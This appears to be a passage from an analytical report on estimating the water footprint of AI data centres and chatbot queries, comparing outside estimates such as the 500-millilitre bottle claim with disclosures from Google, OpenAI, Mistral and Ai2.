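Alston and colleagues estimated this response for Michigan. Their model chooses the cheapest set of generators able to meet demand in each hour, first without a data centre and then with one, and calculates the change in water consumption at each plant. The result for a site with 200 megawatts of computing equipment works out at about 1.45 litres per kilowatt-hour. This approach is better for deciding whether and where to build, but it requires a simulation whose assumptions outsiders may find hard to check. The Michigan model reduces the state's grid to four regions joined by four lines.

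The water intensity of the added electricity in the Michigan model varied by about 50% from month to month, even though the data centre's demand was steady. An annual average is easier to obtain and good enough for a site that runs evenly all year, but it is a poor estimate for a six-week training run or for the strain on a river in August. In one Michigan subbasin, the extra consumption strained supplies most from July to September, when the river was lower and the plants responding to the added demand used more water. Hourly figures would help further, but EIA publishes plants' water data monthly.

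Location-based accounting estimates water use from the physical mix of power plants on the local grid. Contract-based accounting, often called market-based, uses the electricity the company has agreed to buy, which may come from a wind farm in another region. Li and colleagues use the location-based method, as do Guidi and Dominici.

Companies deserve some credit for contracts that pay for wind or solar farms that nobody would otherwise have built. But a contract with a distant wind farm doesn't replace the water that a power station takes from its local river when the wind drops. Guidi and Dominici point out that new wind and solar farms will lower the location-based figure anyway once they are running. Contracts for "carbon-free" power need a closer look because the term can include nuclear plants and dams, which have the two highest water factors in the table. As ITIF notes, LBNL's estimate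 leaves out power purchase agreements and the electricity that data centres get from on-site generators.

### Withdrawal and the Ceres analysis

The choice between consumption and withdrawal can outweigh all of these, since US power plants withdraw about 14 times as much water as they consume. Withdrawal ranges from zero to more than 200 litres, and consumption from zero to less than 5, across the combinations of fuel and cooling system that Masanet reviews.

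Consumption is the better measure of how much water people downstream lose. Withdrawal measures how much water a plant needs to keep running, which matters in a drought, and how much it may return warm enough to harm a river. A plant that replaces once-through cooling with a cooling tower withdraws far less water but consumes more, because more evaporates.

In August 2026 Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on sustainability, published an analysis of seven states with about half of US data centres: Arizona, California, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, Texas and Virginia. Ceres estimated that generating electricity for the data centres in these states took about 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater (13 trillion litres) in 2024. According to ESG Dive, it projects 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons for 2030.

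The Ceres figure is for water withdrawals, as Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* makes clear, although some coverage calls it water use. LBNL's estimate of 211 billion gallons for the whole country in 2023 is for consumption. The Ceres figure covers only about half the data centres but is 16 times as large, mostly because it counts withdrawals rather than consumption.

Ceres began with the EIA's records of individual power plants. Only 194 of more than 1,400 plants reported their water use, according to Latitude Media, so Ceres estimated the rest using the World Resources Institute's water-use factors. It then assigned data centres a share of the water used by each state's power plants equal to their share of the state's electricity. Ceres acknowledges that this method ignores electricity that crosses state lines.

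The total looks high even for withdrawals. Alston and colleagues cite an estimate of 192 billion kilowatt-hours for all US data centres in 2024. If the seven states used half of that, the Ceres figure comes to about 134 litres per kilowatt-hour, three times the national average of 43.8. Hydropower probably explains part of the excess. California has the largest total, almost 1.4 trillion gallons, which Trellis attributes to its dependence on dams. Masanet notes that the World Resources Institute counts water flowing through a dam's turbines as withdrawn, even if it continues downstream, whereas withdrawal figures normally exclude this water. Turbine flow cannot explain all of the excess, because coal, gas and nuclear plants account for more than 90% of the water in Ohio, Georgia and Virginia.

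Ceres compares its total to 12 times the combined annual water use of Los Angeles, Phoenix and Washington, DC. This compares treated city water with river and reservoir water, most of which continues downstream. Ceres's findings on location may be more useful. According to its summary, reprinted in Maven's Notebook's *Water Behind the Watts* (2026), 66% of the water-using plants are in areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress, where users already withdraw a large share of the available supply.

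### When dry cooling saves water overall

Whether dry cooling saves water overall depends on how much water it takes to generate the extra electricity. Total water per kilowatt-hour of computing is

WUE + PUE × electricity water intensity

Suppose an evaporative site has a WUE of 1.0 litre per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.15, and a dry-cooled site has a WUE of zero and a PUE of 1.35. For each kilowatt-hour used by the computing equipment, the dry-cooled site uses 1.0 litre less water on site but draws 0.20 kilowatt-hours more from the grid. The two sites use the same total amount of water if generating the electricity takes 1.0 ÷ 0.20 = 5 litres per kilowatt-hour. If it takes less, the dry-cooled site uses less water in total.

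| Grid figure | Water intensity (L/kWh) | Evaporative site, total (L) | Dry site, total (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1.29 | 2.48 | 1.74 |
| US average, Li and colleagues | 3.14 | 4.61 | 4.24 |
| US average, LBNL | 4.35 | 6.00 | 5.87 |
| Washington State | 9.50 | 11.93 | 12.83 |

Dry cooling comes out worse only in Washington, and only because the World Resources Institute's factors, according to Masanet, attribute all gross evaporation from reservoirs to electricity. If hydropower were counted as using no water, Washington's figure would fall well below 5 litres, since no other plant type in Guidi and Dominici's list exceeds 2.5 litres.

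The more detailed Michigan model produces a similar result. Replacing a water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled one raised the site's electricity use by 32%, from 3.08 to 4.06 billion kilowatt-hours a year, but cut its total water consumption by 44%, from 10.9 to 6.1 billion litres, even though the water consumed at power stations rose by about a third. A hybrid system used the least electricity of the three and consumed 7.2 billion litres of water in total.

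Those sizes depend on deliberately pessimistic inputs. The model's figures imply a PUE of about 1.76 for the water-cooled site and 2.32 for the air-cooled one, far above the 1.17 that Microsoft reports across its data centres. Newer equipment may also reduce the extra energy that dry cooling uses. Masanet expects that AI servers that can run on coolant at 45°C or warmer could use efficient dry cooling in many places. If the dry site's PUE were 1.20 instead of 1.35, the break-even point would rise from 5 to 20 litres per kilowatt-hour.

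The break-even calculation counts all litres equally. A town short of drinking water might reasonably prefer dry cooling even on a grid above the 5-litre break-even point, if the power stations draw on a large river elsewhere. But dry cooling needs most of its extra electricity on hot days, and *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* notes that local power networks are often already under strain.

### Whether operators control this water

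Most operators publish only their on-site water use. Google told Latitude Media that it concentrates its reporting on direct use, "where we have operational control to drive immediate conservation". This reasoning has some merit, because a data centre manager can repair a cooling tower but cannot decide how a utility cools a nuclear plant.

However, operators decide where to build, how to cool the building and what electricity to buy, and each choice affects how much water is used to generate their electricity. For this reason, *Balancing Bits and Drops* treats that water use as something operators can influence. Google says its purchases of carbon-free energy reduce its indirect water use. Some companies are also moving closer to direct control over generation. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all plan to build gas plants, and ESG Dive reports that Oracle replaced planned gas turbines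 with fuel cells that need no cooling towers.

A background paper from the California State Assembly raises two other objections. Power stations' water already appears in the electricity sector's accounts, so adding it to data centres' totals can count it twice. And if the power station draws on a different source, the figure is of little use to the town that supplies the data centre and may mislead it. Both are good reasons to report electricity water separately from on-site water and to say where the power stations are, but the water still matters. When Alston and colleagues modelled three data centres proposed for southeast Michigan, 43% of the water consumption occurred at power stations. In one subbasin with no data centre nearby, consumption rose from 4.4% to about 5.9% of the water supply, an increase that the data centres' own meters would not have recorded.

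## Estimates of a model's water use made from outside the company

Outside researchers estimate the energy a model used and convert that to water use, because they can rarely read a data centre's meters or find out which servers ran the model. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but the energy is hard to estimate for most current models because developers don't disclose the models' size or the hardware that runs them.

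### The equation

Most outside estimates follow an equation from Li and colleagues:

Water = Σ eₜ × (WUEₜ + PUEₜ × EWIFₜ) + (T ÷ T₀) × M

Σ sums over time steps of ten minutes to an hour. In each step, e is the energy in kilowatt-hours that the servers use for the model. Multiplying e by WUE gives the on-site water, and multiplying it by PUE and the electricity water intensity (EWIF) gives the electricity water. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025), which estimates the footprints of 30 models, uses an equivalent formula that starts from the site's total energy and divides it by PUE before multiplying by WUE to get the on-site water.

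The last term is the embodied water. M is the water used to make the hardware, T₀ is the hardware's working life and T is how long the model occupied it. If making a server took 20,000 litres and the server lasted five years, a job that occupied it for a month would account for about 330 litres.

Analysts usually leave out the water used to make the hardware. *How Hungry is AI?* does so partly because assigning a server's whole manufacturing footprint to current queries would overstate each query's water use, but spreading the footprint over the server's working life prevents that. The shortage of data from chip makers is a better reason. Samanta, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Water Footprint of Datacenter Applications* that the results depend on whether an analyst counts manufacturing and decommissioning, and they call for a standard method.

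The time steps let an analyst use hourly values of WUE and EWIF, but the hourly detail adds little if those values are as doubtful as they were in an early version of Li and colleagues' paper. They applied the equation to LaMDA, a Google chatbot model whose training used about 451 megawatt-hours. Google had not disclosed where or when it trained LaMDA, so they tried four of Google's US sites and different starting months. They also had no hourly WUE, so they calculated it from the wet-bulb temperature with a formula for one commercial cooling tower. At five cycles of concentration and a wet-bulb temperature of 24°C, the formula gives 5.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, about three times what a tower should withdraw to remove the servers' heat.

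### The GPT-3 training estimate

With annual averages in place of hourly values, the sum becomes a single multiplication. This is how Li and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of this kind, for the training of GPT-3. They took 1,287 megawatt-hours of server energy, a WUE of 0.55, a PUE of 1.17 and an EWIF of 3.142:

On site: 1,287,000 × 0.55 = 0.71 million litres

At power stations: 1,287,000 × 1.17 × 3.142 = 4.73 million litres

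The estimated total is about 5.4 million litres of water, none of it metered. It excludes failed runs and preliminary experiments. The water usage effectiveness (WUE) is an average for Microsoft's US data centres, and the electricity water intensity factor (EWIF) is a US average.

The early version of the paper estimated a total of 3.5 million litres. It used the same figures for energy and on-site water, but a PUE of 1.2 and an EWIF of 1.8, which left out hydropower. The estimate therefore rose by more than half without any new information about GPT-3.

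Li and colleagues also calculated how much water the same training run would have consumed at Microsoft's other locations. The estimates range from 2.3 million litres in Ireland to 15.3 million in Washington State, where most of the consumption is evaporation from reservoirs. The figure of 5.4 million litres is an average across locations whose estimates differ by a factor of almost seven.

### The 500-millilitre bottle

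The claim that a chatbot "drinks" a bottle of water comes from the same paper. It rests on the 0.004 kilowatt-hours, or 4 watt-hours (Wh), that Li and colleagues assumed for a medium-length response. At the US averages,

0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.142) = 0.017 litres

At about 17 millilitres of water per response, a 500-millilitre bottle covers about 30 responses. Across Microsoft's locations, the number of responses per bottle ranges from 10.5 in Washington State to 70.4 in Ireland, though the paper's text gives a range of 10 to 50. Only 2.2 of the 17 millilitres evaporate at the data centre, so a bottle would cover more than 200 responses if only on-site water were counted.

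The early version had a similar range, 20 to 50 questions and answers, but its spread came from varying WUE between 0.5 and 5 litres per kilowatt-hour while holding the water used to generate electricity fixed.

Popular versions of the claim are often much stronger. Omni Calculator, a website, puts the water consumption of an average 100-word email from GPT-4 at around 500 millilitres, although the GPT-3 calculation did not cover GPT-4. At the US averages above, the email would need about 118 Wh of server energy. *How Hungry is AI?* estimates 1.8 Wh for a GPT-4 query with a 300-token answer, which is longer than the email. Omni Calculator also puts ChatGPT's water consumption at 1.174 billion gallons a month, or about 53 billion litres a year. *How Hungry is AI?* projects that GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for much of 2025, would consume 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres that year.

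Even the original claim looks too high for an ordinary chat, based on later energy figures. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put a ChatGPT query at about 0.34 Wh, according to UNESCO. If that is server energy, the US averages give 1.4 millilitres of water per query, or about 350 queries per bottle. The GPT-4o projection gives 1.7 to 2.0 millilitres per query, or 250 to 290 queries per bottle.

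Li and colleagues considered 4 Wh conservative. They cited about 10 Wh for a medium-sized request to Llama-3-70B, a much smaller model than GPT-3, on Nvidia H100 servers that had to meet response-time targets. *How Hungry is AI?* estimates 2.9 Wh for the same model with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Differences in request size and the spare capacity that operators keep to answer quickly may each explain some of the gap.

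A response can also use more water than the paper claimed. A medium-length GPT-5 query at the highest reasoning setting is estimated to use 17.15 Wh including cooling, which corresponds to about 62 millilitres of water, or eight responses per 500-millilitre bottle.

### Inferring energy from response speed

None of these estimates for closed models, whose developers keep the design private, uses measured power. *How Hungry is AI?* starts with a commercial service's response time, which anyone can measure. It then assumes a type of server and a batch size (the number of queries the server handles at once), and multiplies the response time by one query's share of the server's power.

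Suppose a server is rated at 10 kilowatts and one query in a batch of eight accounts for 6.5% of that, or 650 watts. If the answer takes four seconds, the query uses 2,600 joules, or 0.72 Wh, not counting the energy used for cooling.

An answer can be slow for reasons that have little to do with how much energy it uses. When an operator puts more queries in each batch, each answer usually takes longer but uses less energy. An analyst who assumes a fixed batch size of eight will mistake the slower answers for higher energy use.

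This may be why some of the published results look odd. *How Hungry is AI?* estimates that GPT-4o mini uses slightly more energy than the larger GPT-4o on long queries, at 3.10 Wh against 2.88 Wh. The paper infers that OpenAI runs the smaller model on older A100 chips, because it responds more slowly than it should on newer ones. A statistical test in the paper finds a significant difference in estimated energy between OpenAI's and Microsoft's versions of GPT-4o mini. This supports a difference between the two services but can't establish that the chips cause it.

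Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters, but their estimated energy use for a long query is 19.2 Wh and 1.4 Wh, respectively. Hosting may well make a large difference to real energy use, but response times are not enough to determine whether it makes a thirteenfold difference here.

### Inferring energy from the size of the model

*EcoLogits* (Rincé and Banse, 2025) is an open-source software package, maintained by the French-founded non-profit GenAI Impact, that estimates the footprint of each request a program sends to a commercial model. In measurements of open models, energy per token rises roughly in line with the number of parameters, and EcoLogits applies the same relationship to closed models.

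The package also assigns each request a share of the impact of manufacturing the server. *Toward a Sustainable Software Architecture Community* (2026) gives this share, for carbon, as the request's duration divided by the server's lifetime, the same rule as in the embodied term above. Rincé and Banse list energy, carbon and abiotic depletion among the package's outputs, but not water. GenAI Impact's online calculator still marked water as "Upcoming" in April 2025.

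Haverford College's *Methodology*, written for a browser extension that estimates the footprint of ChatGPT and Gemini requests, combines the EcoLogits energy equations with the water equation of Li and colleagues. For ChatGPT, it assumes a model with 900 billion parameters, of which 300 billion are active for each token. At 16 bits per parameter, plus a 20% allowance, the model needs 2,160 gigabytes of memory. That requires at least 27 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, or 32 when rounded up to a power of two. With 64 queries in a batch, a 300-token answer uses about 2.1 Wh of server energy.

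For the assumed model size and batch size, the equations predict about four tokens per second, but Haverford's own input for GPT-5.5, taken from public speed tests, is 65. The real service must therefore differ a good deal from the assumed one, in its model, its hardware or how it runs them. The method uses the observed speed to estimate the energy used by the processors and other parts around the accelerators, but it still estimates the accelerators' energy, which is nearly all of the total, from the assumed size.

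Rincé and Banse acknowledge that estimates for closed models require "educated guesses" about parameter counts and hardware. According to RESET's *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*, the team draws on leaks and estimates of development costs, and added minimum and maximum values to its calculator in 2025. The team's spreadsheet of assumptions, GenAI Impact's *Supplemental material*, opens with a warning that the data might not be accurate.

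Other ways of estimating a model's size are no more reliable. Scope3, a company that measures carbon footprints, estimates parameter count from price, using a regression for each popular provider. Prices tend to rise with size, but they also depend on competition and profit margins. Two estimates of GPT-5.5's size, based on its answers to test questions, were 1.5 trillion and 9.7 trillion parameters, both far above Haverford's assumption.

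Estimation tools sometimes have no usable estimate for a model. *Quantifying the Relationship Between Clinical Safety and Environmental Impact in Therapeutic LLMs* (2026) used EcoLogits to compare models that act as therapists and had to exclude several it did not support, including Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.20. Excluding them was better than inventing values, but it left out some of the models that readers would most want to compare.

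### Scaling from one published figure

Pachot and Petit (2026), in *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts*, start from Google's published 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt and scale it to 41 models. Their formula for a model's energy per request is

E = 0.24 × (P ÷ 180)^α × (V ÷ 1,990)^β

P is the model's active parameters in billions, adjusted for its architecture, the length of text it can take in and how the provider serves it. The 180 is an assumed value for Google's model. V is the number of input tokens plus 1.8 times the number of output tokens, because output takes more work. The 1,990 is the value of V for a reference request with 1,000 input tokens and 550 output tokens. The exponents α and β are both 0.85 in the low case, while in the high case α is 1.05 and β is 1.0.

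For a model with twice the adjusted parameters of Google's and a request twice the reference size, the low case gives 0.78 Wh and the high case 0.99 Wh. These exponents alone give a narrow range, given that outsiders may be wrong about the parameter count by a factor of several. But Pachot and Petit also let the adjustments to P vary between cases, which can widen the range.

This approach's strength is that a user can see and challenge every assumption. It estimates only energy and carbon, so an analyst who wants a water figure must apply the conversion separately. Pachot and Petit present the results as screening values for comparison and do not test them against published measurements of other models.

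### Inferring training energy from computation

For training, analysts can use the total number of arithmetic operations, which developers sometimes publish and outsiders sometimes estimate. Dividing this total by a chip's peak speed gives the minimum number of chip-hours. The true number is higher because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, compared this minimum with reported chip-hours where they had both, and found that training ran at about 27% of peak speed. They assume the same percentage for models with no reported duration. A run that reached 40% would have needed about a third fewer chip-hours than they estimate. Even with this method, they could cover only 26% of the 897 models in a database from the research group Epoch AI.

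For GPT-4, they multiplied the estimated training time by the number of chips and got 57 million GPU-hours. From this they estimated that the servers used 27.4 gigawatt-hours, or 32.8 including cooling and other overheads. They did not estimate water use because they found too little recent, good-quality data. The WUE and EWIF from the GPT-3 example would give about 118 million litres, 22 times as much as for GPT-3.

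Pachot and Petit also estimate training energy, assuming 20 training tokens per parameter where no better figure exists. Their result for Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.26 gigawatt-hours, which is hard to believe because it is slightly less than the figure Li and colleagues used for GPT-3, a model five years older. Their figure for GPT-5.2 is 102 gigawatt-hours, so the method can produce estimates for two leading models that differ by a factor of 80, based on very little evidence.

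### Tests against published values

In one of two tests, *How Hungry is AI?* compares its estimate of 0.42 Wh for a short GPT-4o query with Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh and describes them as within 19%. The estimate is 24% higher than Altman's figure, which is still close. But the match depends on comparing Altman's figure with the estimate for a short query. The paper's estimate for a medium-length query is 1.2 Wh, more than three times Altman's figure.

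The second test compares carbon emissions. For a 400-token answer from Mistral Large 2, a model from the French developer Mistral, the estimate scales to 1.09 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Mistral published 1.14 grams. This is encouraging, although errors in energy and grid intensity can cancel out and still produce a correct carbon figure.

*How Hungry is AI?* does not test its water estimates. Its figures for GPT-4o imply about 9.7 millilitres of water per gram of carbon dioxide. If that ratio also held for Mistral's model, the 400-token answer would consume about 10.5 millilitres, less than a quarter of the 45 millilitres Mistral published. Mistral's figure may include water that the paper leaves out, so the gap does not prove the estimate wrong, but it does mean that agreement on carbon is little evidence that the water estimates are right.

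Comparing outside estimates with each other is less reassuring. The reference request used by Pachot and Petit falls between the short and medium queries in *How Hungry is AI?*, so its energy use should fall between theirs.

| Model | *How Hungry is AI?*, short query: 100 tokens in, 300 out (Wh) | *How Hungry is AI?*, medium query: 1,000 in, 1,000 out (Wh) | Pachot and Petit: 1,000 in, 550 out (Wh) |
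|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.58 | 1.90 | 0.016 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.27 | 4.53 | 0.10 |

The two methods differ by a factor of at least 37 for GPT-4o mini and at least 12 for Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama gap is more worrying because that model's size is public.

Outside estimates can also be either too high or too low. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) says that outside benchmarks may overstate the energy used in production because they test open models that are probably not the most efficient, and because they can't batch prompts as well as a service with heavy traffic. It also warns that measurements with a narrow boundary, which leave out parts of the system, can be far too low.

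### Which input matters most

The table below starts with a short GPT-4o query that uses 0.37 Wh of server energy. With the WUE, PUE and EWIF from the GPT-3 example, its estimated water use is 1.6 millilitres. Each row then changes one input and holds the others fixed.

| Input changed | Range | Water per query (ml) | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.05 to 1.28 | 1.4 to 1.7 | 1.2 |
| WUE | 0.03 to 1.15 L/kWh | 1.4 to 1.8 | 1.3 |
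| Batch size | 16 to 4 queries | 0.9 to 2.8 | 3.2 |
| EWIF | 1.29 to 9.50 L/kWh | 0.8 to 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Length of query | Short to long | 1.6 to 10.6 | 6.8 |

The PUE range is the one Haverford uses for Microsoft and Google. The WUE range runs from Microsoft's average for Europe, the Middle East and Africa to Google's worldwide figure. The EWIF range runs from the figure for Texas to the one for Washington State. The effects of batch size and query length come from *How Hungry is AI?*, in which doubling the batch cuts energy per query by a little under half.

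Varying water usage effectiveness (WUE) hardly changes the estimate of total water consumption, but the same range of WUE changes the estimate of on-site water alone by a factor of 38. A town's water manager and a researcher estimating total consumption therefore need different data.

Batch size and model size affect a water estimate by changing the energy estimate. Haverford assumes batches of 64, and *How Hungry is AI?* assumes eight. In Haverford's equations, reducing the batch size from 64 to eight doubles the energy used for a short answer, and halving both assumed parameter counts cuts it by about 70%.

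Li and colleagues had an energy figure for GPT-3's training, so most of the uncertainty in their water estimate came from the location. For a closed model, most of it usually comes from the energy, because estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of ten or more. The two errors multiply. If the energy could be off by a factor of three in either direction and the electricity water intensity factor (EWIF) by a factor of two, the highest estimate of the water used to generate the electricity is 36 times the lowest.

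### The trouble with "one prompt"

Even a perfect energy reading would not settle what counts as a prompt. GPT-5 can answer immediately or first generate a long chain of reasoning, and a routing system may choose between these without the user asking. *How Hungry is AI?* estimates that GPT-5 uses 0.67 Wh for a short query with minimal reasoning and 33.8 Wh for a long one with high reasoning. At the US averages, this is about 2.4 to 122 millilitres of water, a fiftyfold range for one product.

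Per-query estimates are harder to apply to agents, because an agent given one instruction may call the model dozens of times as it reads files, runs programs and corrects its mistakes. Each call can include much of the text from earlier ones. *How Hungry is AI?* does not cover such tasks, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Fifty calls, each the size of its long GPT-4o query (10,000 tokens in and 1,500 out), would use about 144 Wh of electricity and roughly half a litre of water. The real figure might be much lower if the provider reuses its work on repeated text, or higher if the agent runs for hours.

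Some of the tools also miss part of the energy that agents use. In the EcoLogits equations as Haverford gives them, the accelerators' energy depends only on output tokens, so a call that reads a long document and replies with one line appears to use almost no energy. An estimator that counts only the visible answer will also miss hidden reasoning.

The study of therapist models reports its results per million output tokens rather than per prompt. This is a steadier unit and a sensible one for comparing the footprint of generating text. But if two models have the same footprint per million tokens, one that writes 5,000 tokens to complete a task uses five times as much water as one that writes 1,000.

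## Measurements published by those who train and run models

Developers can measure what outside researchers have to guess, such as which machines ran a model, how much power they drew and how many requests they processed. Only a few developers have used such measurements to publish a water figure, and their figures for a single text request range from about 0.01 to 45 millilitres. They mostly measure electricity or computing time, then calculate water use with the same kinds of conversion factor that outside researchers use.

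### Google's measurement of a Gemini prompt

In August 2025, Google published the most detailed study of a working service, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues). Google's researchers listed every model behind the Gemini app, including those that only rank or route prompts, and identified the machines assigned to each. They measured power at the machines' power supplies and divided the energy used over a day or more by the number of prompts. For May 2025, the median text prompt came to 0.24 watt-hours (Wh).

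| Component | Wh per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators in use | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for surges and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other site overheads | 0.02 |

Laboratory benchmarks often count only the first row. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, they got 0.10 Wh from the same records, less than half the figure Google published.

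For the water, they subtracted the site overheads and multiplied the rest by Google's water usage effectiveness (WUE) of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour, which is the same as 1.15 millilitres per watt-hour:

0.22 × 1.15 = 0.25 millilitres

The published figure is 0.26 millilitres, presumably because Google used unrounded inputs. The WUE is the previous year's average for the data centres that run Google's language models. It counts only the fresh water that Google consumes, which is about 80% of what it withdraws. Counting withdrawal instead would give about 0.33 millilitres. Amazon's comparison of Google's 1.15 with its own 0.12 understates the gap, because Google's figure measures consumption and Amazon's measures withdrawal. Because the WUE is averaged over many sites and a whole year, 0.26 millilitres is not the amount of water evaporated for any particular prompt.

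"Median" also has an unusual meaning here. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and took the value for the model that served the middle prompt. Suppose one model answers 60% of prompts at an average of 0.2 Wh, a second answers 30% at 0.5 Wh and a third answers 10% at 5 Wh. The median under this method is 0.2 Wh, but the mean is 0.77 Wh. Google chose the median because a few very demanding prompts would distort the mean as a picture of typical use, which is a fair reason. But calculating the service's total water use from the number of prompts requires the mean, which Google did not publish.

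### The water Google left out

The study excludes water used at power stations, in chip factories and for training. Shaolei Ren, a co-author of Li and colleagues' paper on AI's water use, objected that Google was "hiding the critical information", according to PC Gamer's *'They’re just hiding the critical information'*. He objected partly to Google's description of its 0.26 millilitres as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates. One of those estimates, up to 50 millilitres from Li and colleagues, includes water used at power stations. Their on-site figure at US averages was 2.2 millilitres, so Google's figure is about an eighth of theirs when both count only on-site water.

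PC Gamer reports that Ren and Alex de Vries-Gao, another researcher whose work Google cited, also objected to comparing a median with their averages. The example above shows why this is a good objection.

Google's stated rule was to include energy use under its operational control, but it applied the rule unevenly to environmental effects. Its carbon figure for the same prompt includes emissions from power stations and from making the hardware, while its water figure leaves out the water used in both. Reporting on-site water separately may have merits, but lack of control cannot be the reason for excluding a power station's water when Google counts the power station's carbon.

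A rough correction uses the US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour. Generating 0.24 Wh then consumes 0.75 millilitres, which brings the total to about 1.0 millilitre. The Texas and Washington State factors used earlier would give totals of 0.6 and 2.5 millilitres. Leaving out the water used to generate electricity therefore probably lowers Google's figure by a factor of about four, though the corrected amount is still small.

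In *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, Mytton welcomes the study for its real production data but lists other gaps. Google gave no figures per token and no percentiles, so readers cannot tell how much more a long or difficult prompt uses. The study covers only text prompts in the Gemini app, not images, video or the AI summaries in Google Search. Mytton also asks whether it covers data centres that other companies run for Google.

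The figure is also getting old. Mukherjee (2026) was still raising the power-station criticism in November 2026, in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, and Google's sustainability website still relies on the comparison between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues found that energy per median prompt fell by a factor of 33 between those two months. With the service changing this fast, a figure measured 18 months ago may now be too high or too low.

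OpenAI has published much less. In a June 2025 blog post, Sam Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons of water, or about 0.3 millilitres, but he did not explain what either number covered. Dividing the water by the electricity gives 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour. US power stations consume more than three times that on average, so the water figure probably includes only water used on site at data centres.

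### Mistral's life cycle assessment

Mistral AI drew a much wider boundary. *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) reports a life cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2, which the company carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French ecological transition agency, ADEME. Two other consultancies reviewed the assessment. Carbone 4 says it covers the stages from hardware manufacturing through training to inference, with data from models in real use.

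| | Mistral Large 2, to January 2025 | One 400-token Le Chat response |
|---|---|---|
| Water consumed | 281 million litres | 45 millilitres |
| Abiotic depletion | 660 kg Sb eq | 0.16 mg Sb eq |
| Greenhouse gases | 20,400 tonnes CO₂e | 1.14 grams CO₂e |

The response figures include the electricity used by accelerators, processors and cooling, and a share of the footprint of manufacturing the servers. They leave out users' phones and computers. Mistral reports location-based emissions from electricity, whereas Google reports contract-based ones.

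It is unclear what the left-hand column covers. Mistral AI introduces it as the footprint of training but adds "after 18 months of usage". PC Gamer took the 281 million litres to be for training alone, while The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment* took it to include 18 months of operation. Neither reading fits the dates easily, because Mistral released Large 2 in July 2024, only six months before the cut-off date. The difference could matter, since a billion responses at 45 millilitres each would account for 45 million litres, or 16% of the total.

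Mistral is the only one of these developers to publish a figure for the mineral depletion caused by a single response, 0.16 milligrams, but this figure is less reliable than its figure for water. The company acknowledges that no reliable life cycle inventory exists for GPUs, so it had to approximate the impact of manufacturing them. In the Moshi assessment described earlier, manufacturing caused about 97% of abiotic depletion. If the share is similar for Mistral, nearly all of its figure depends on that approximation.

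Scarcity weights also differ between sources. Mistral AI gives an example in which a kilogram of gold counts as 2.35 kg Sb eq, but van Oers and colleagues put the figure at around 1,000. If gold caused the whole 660 kg Sb eq, that would mean 281 kilograms of gold at the first weight and about 660 grams at the second. A depletion score published without its weights therefore cannot be interpreted, and Mistral's should not be compared with scores from studies that may have used different ones.

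In Mistral's figures, the ratio of water to carbon is oddly higher for a single response than for the model overall, at 39 millilitres per gram of carbon dioxide equivalent compared with 14. The ratio of resource depletion to carbon is also about four times as high for the response. Both differences could arise if inference used cleaner electricity than training, which would lower carbon emissions without much change in water use or resource depletion. This is only a guess, because Mistral did not say where its servers were.

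### Why one figure is 170 times another

A fourth developer's figure helps explain how such differences arise. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does not run a large public service with its OLMo models, so Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) simulated one in *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*. They sent 2,400 chat prompts to a model running on a single H100 GPU and measured the energy. For OLMo 2 7B, their totals work out at 0.22 millilitres of water per prompt when requests arrived about once a second. When all the requests arrived together and the GPU could process them in large batches, the figure was 0.011 millilitres, a twentieth as much for the same model, chip and prompts.

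| Source | Request | Water (ml) | On-site water | Electricity water | Embodied water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Simulated chat prompt, OLMo 2 7B | 0.01–0.22 | Assumed to be zero | Yes | No |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.26 | Yes | No | No |
| Altman | "Average" ChatGPT query, June 2025 | 0.3 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
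| Mistral AI | 400-token Le Chat response | 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Mistral's figure is about 170 times Google's. Adding the water used to generate electricity to Google's figure reduces the ratio to about 45, or to 18 if the electricity is as water-intensive as Washington State's. A large gap remains even after correcting for the omission that critics have focused on.

Embodied water could explain some of the remaining gap, but Mistral did not publish how much of its figure is embodied water. Differences in how the companies count networks may explain a little more. Google left out networks outside its data centres, and *French AI startup discloses full lifecycle consumption and emissions* puts network traffic at less than 1% of each of Mistral's measures. One percent of Mistral's 45 millilitres is 0.45 millilitres, which is more than Google's entire figure. Training does not explain the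 gap, since neither company includes it in the figure for a single request.

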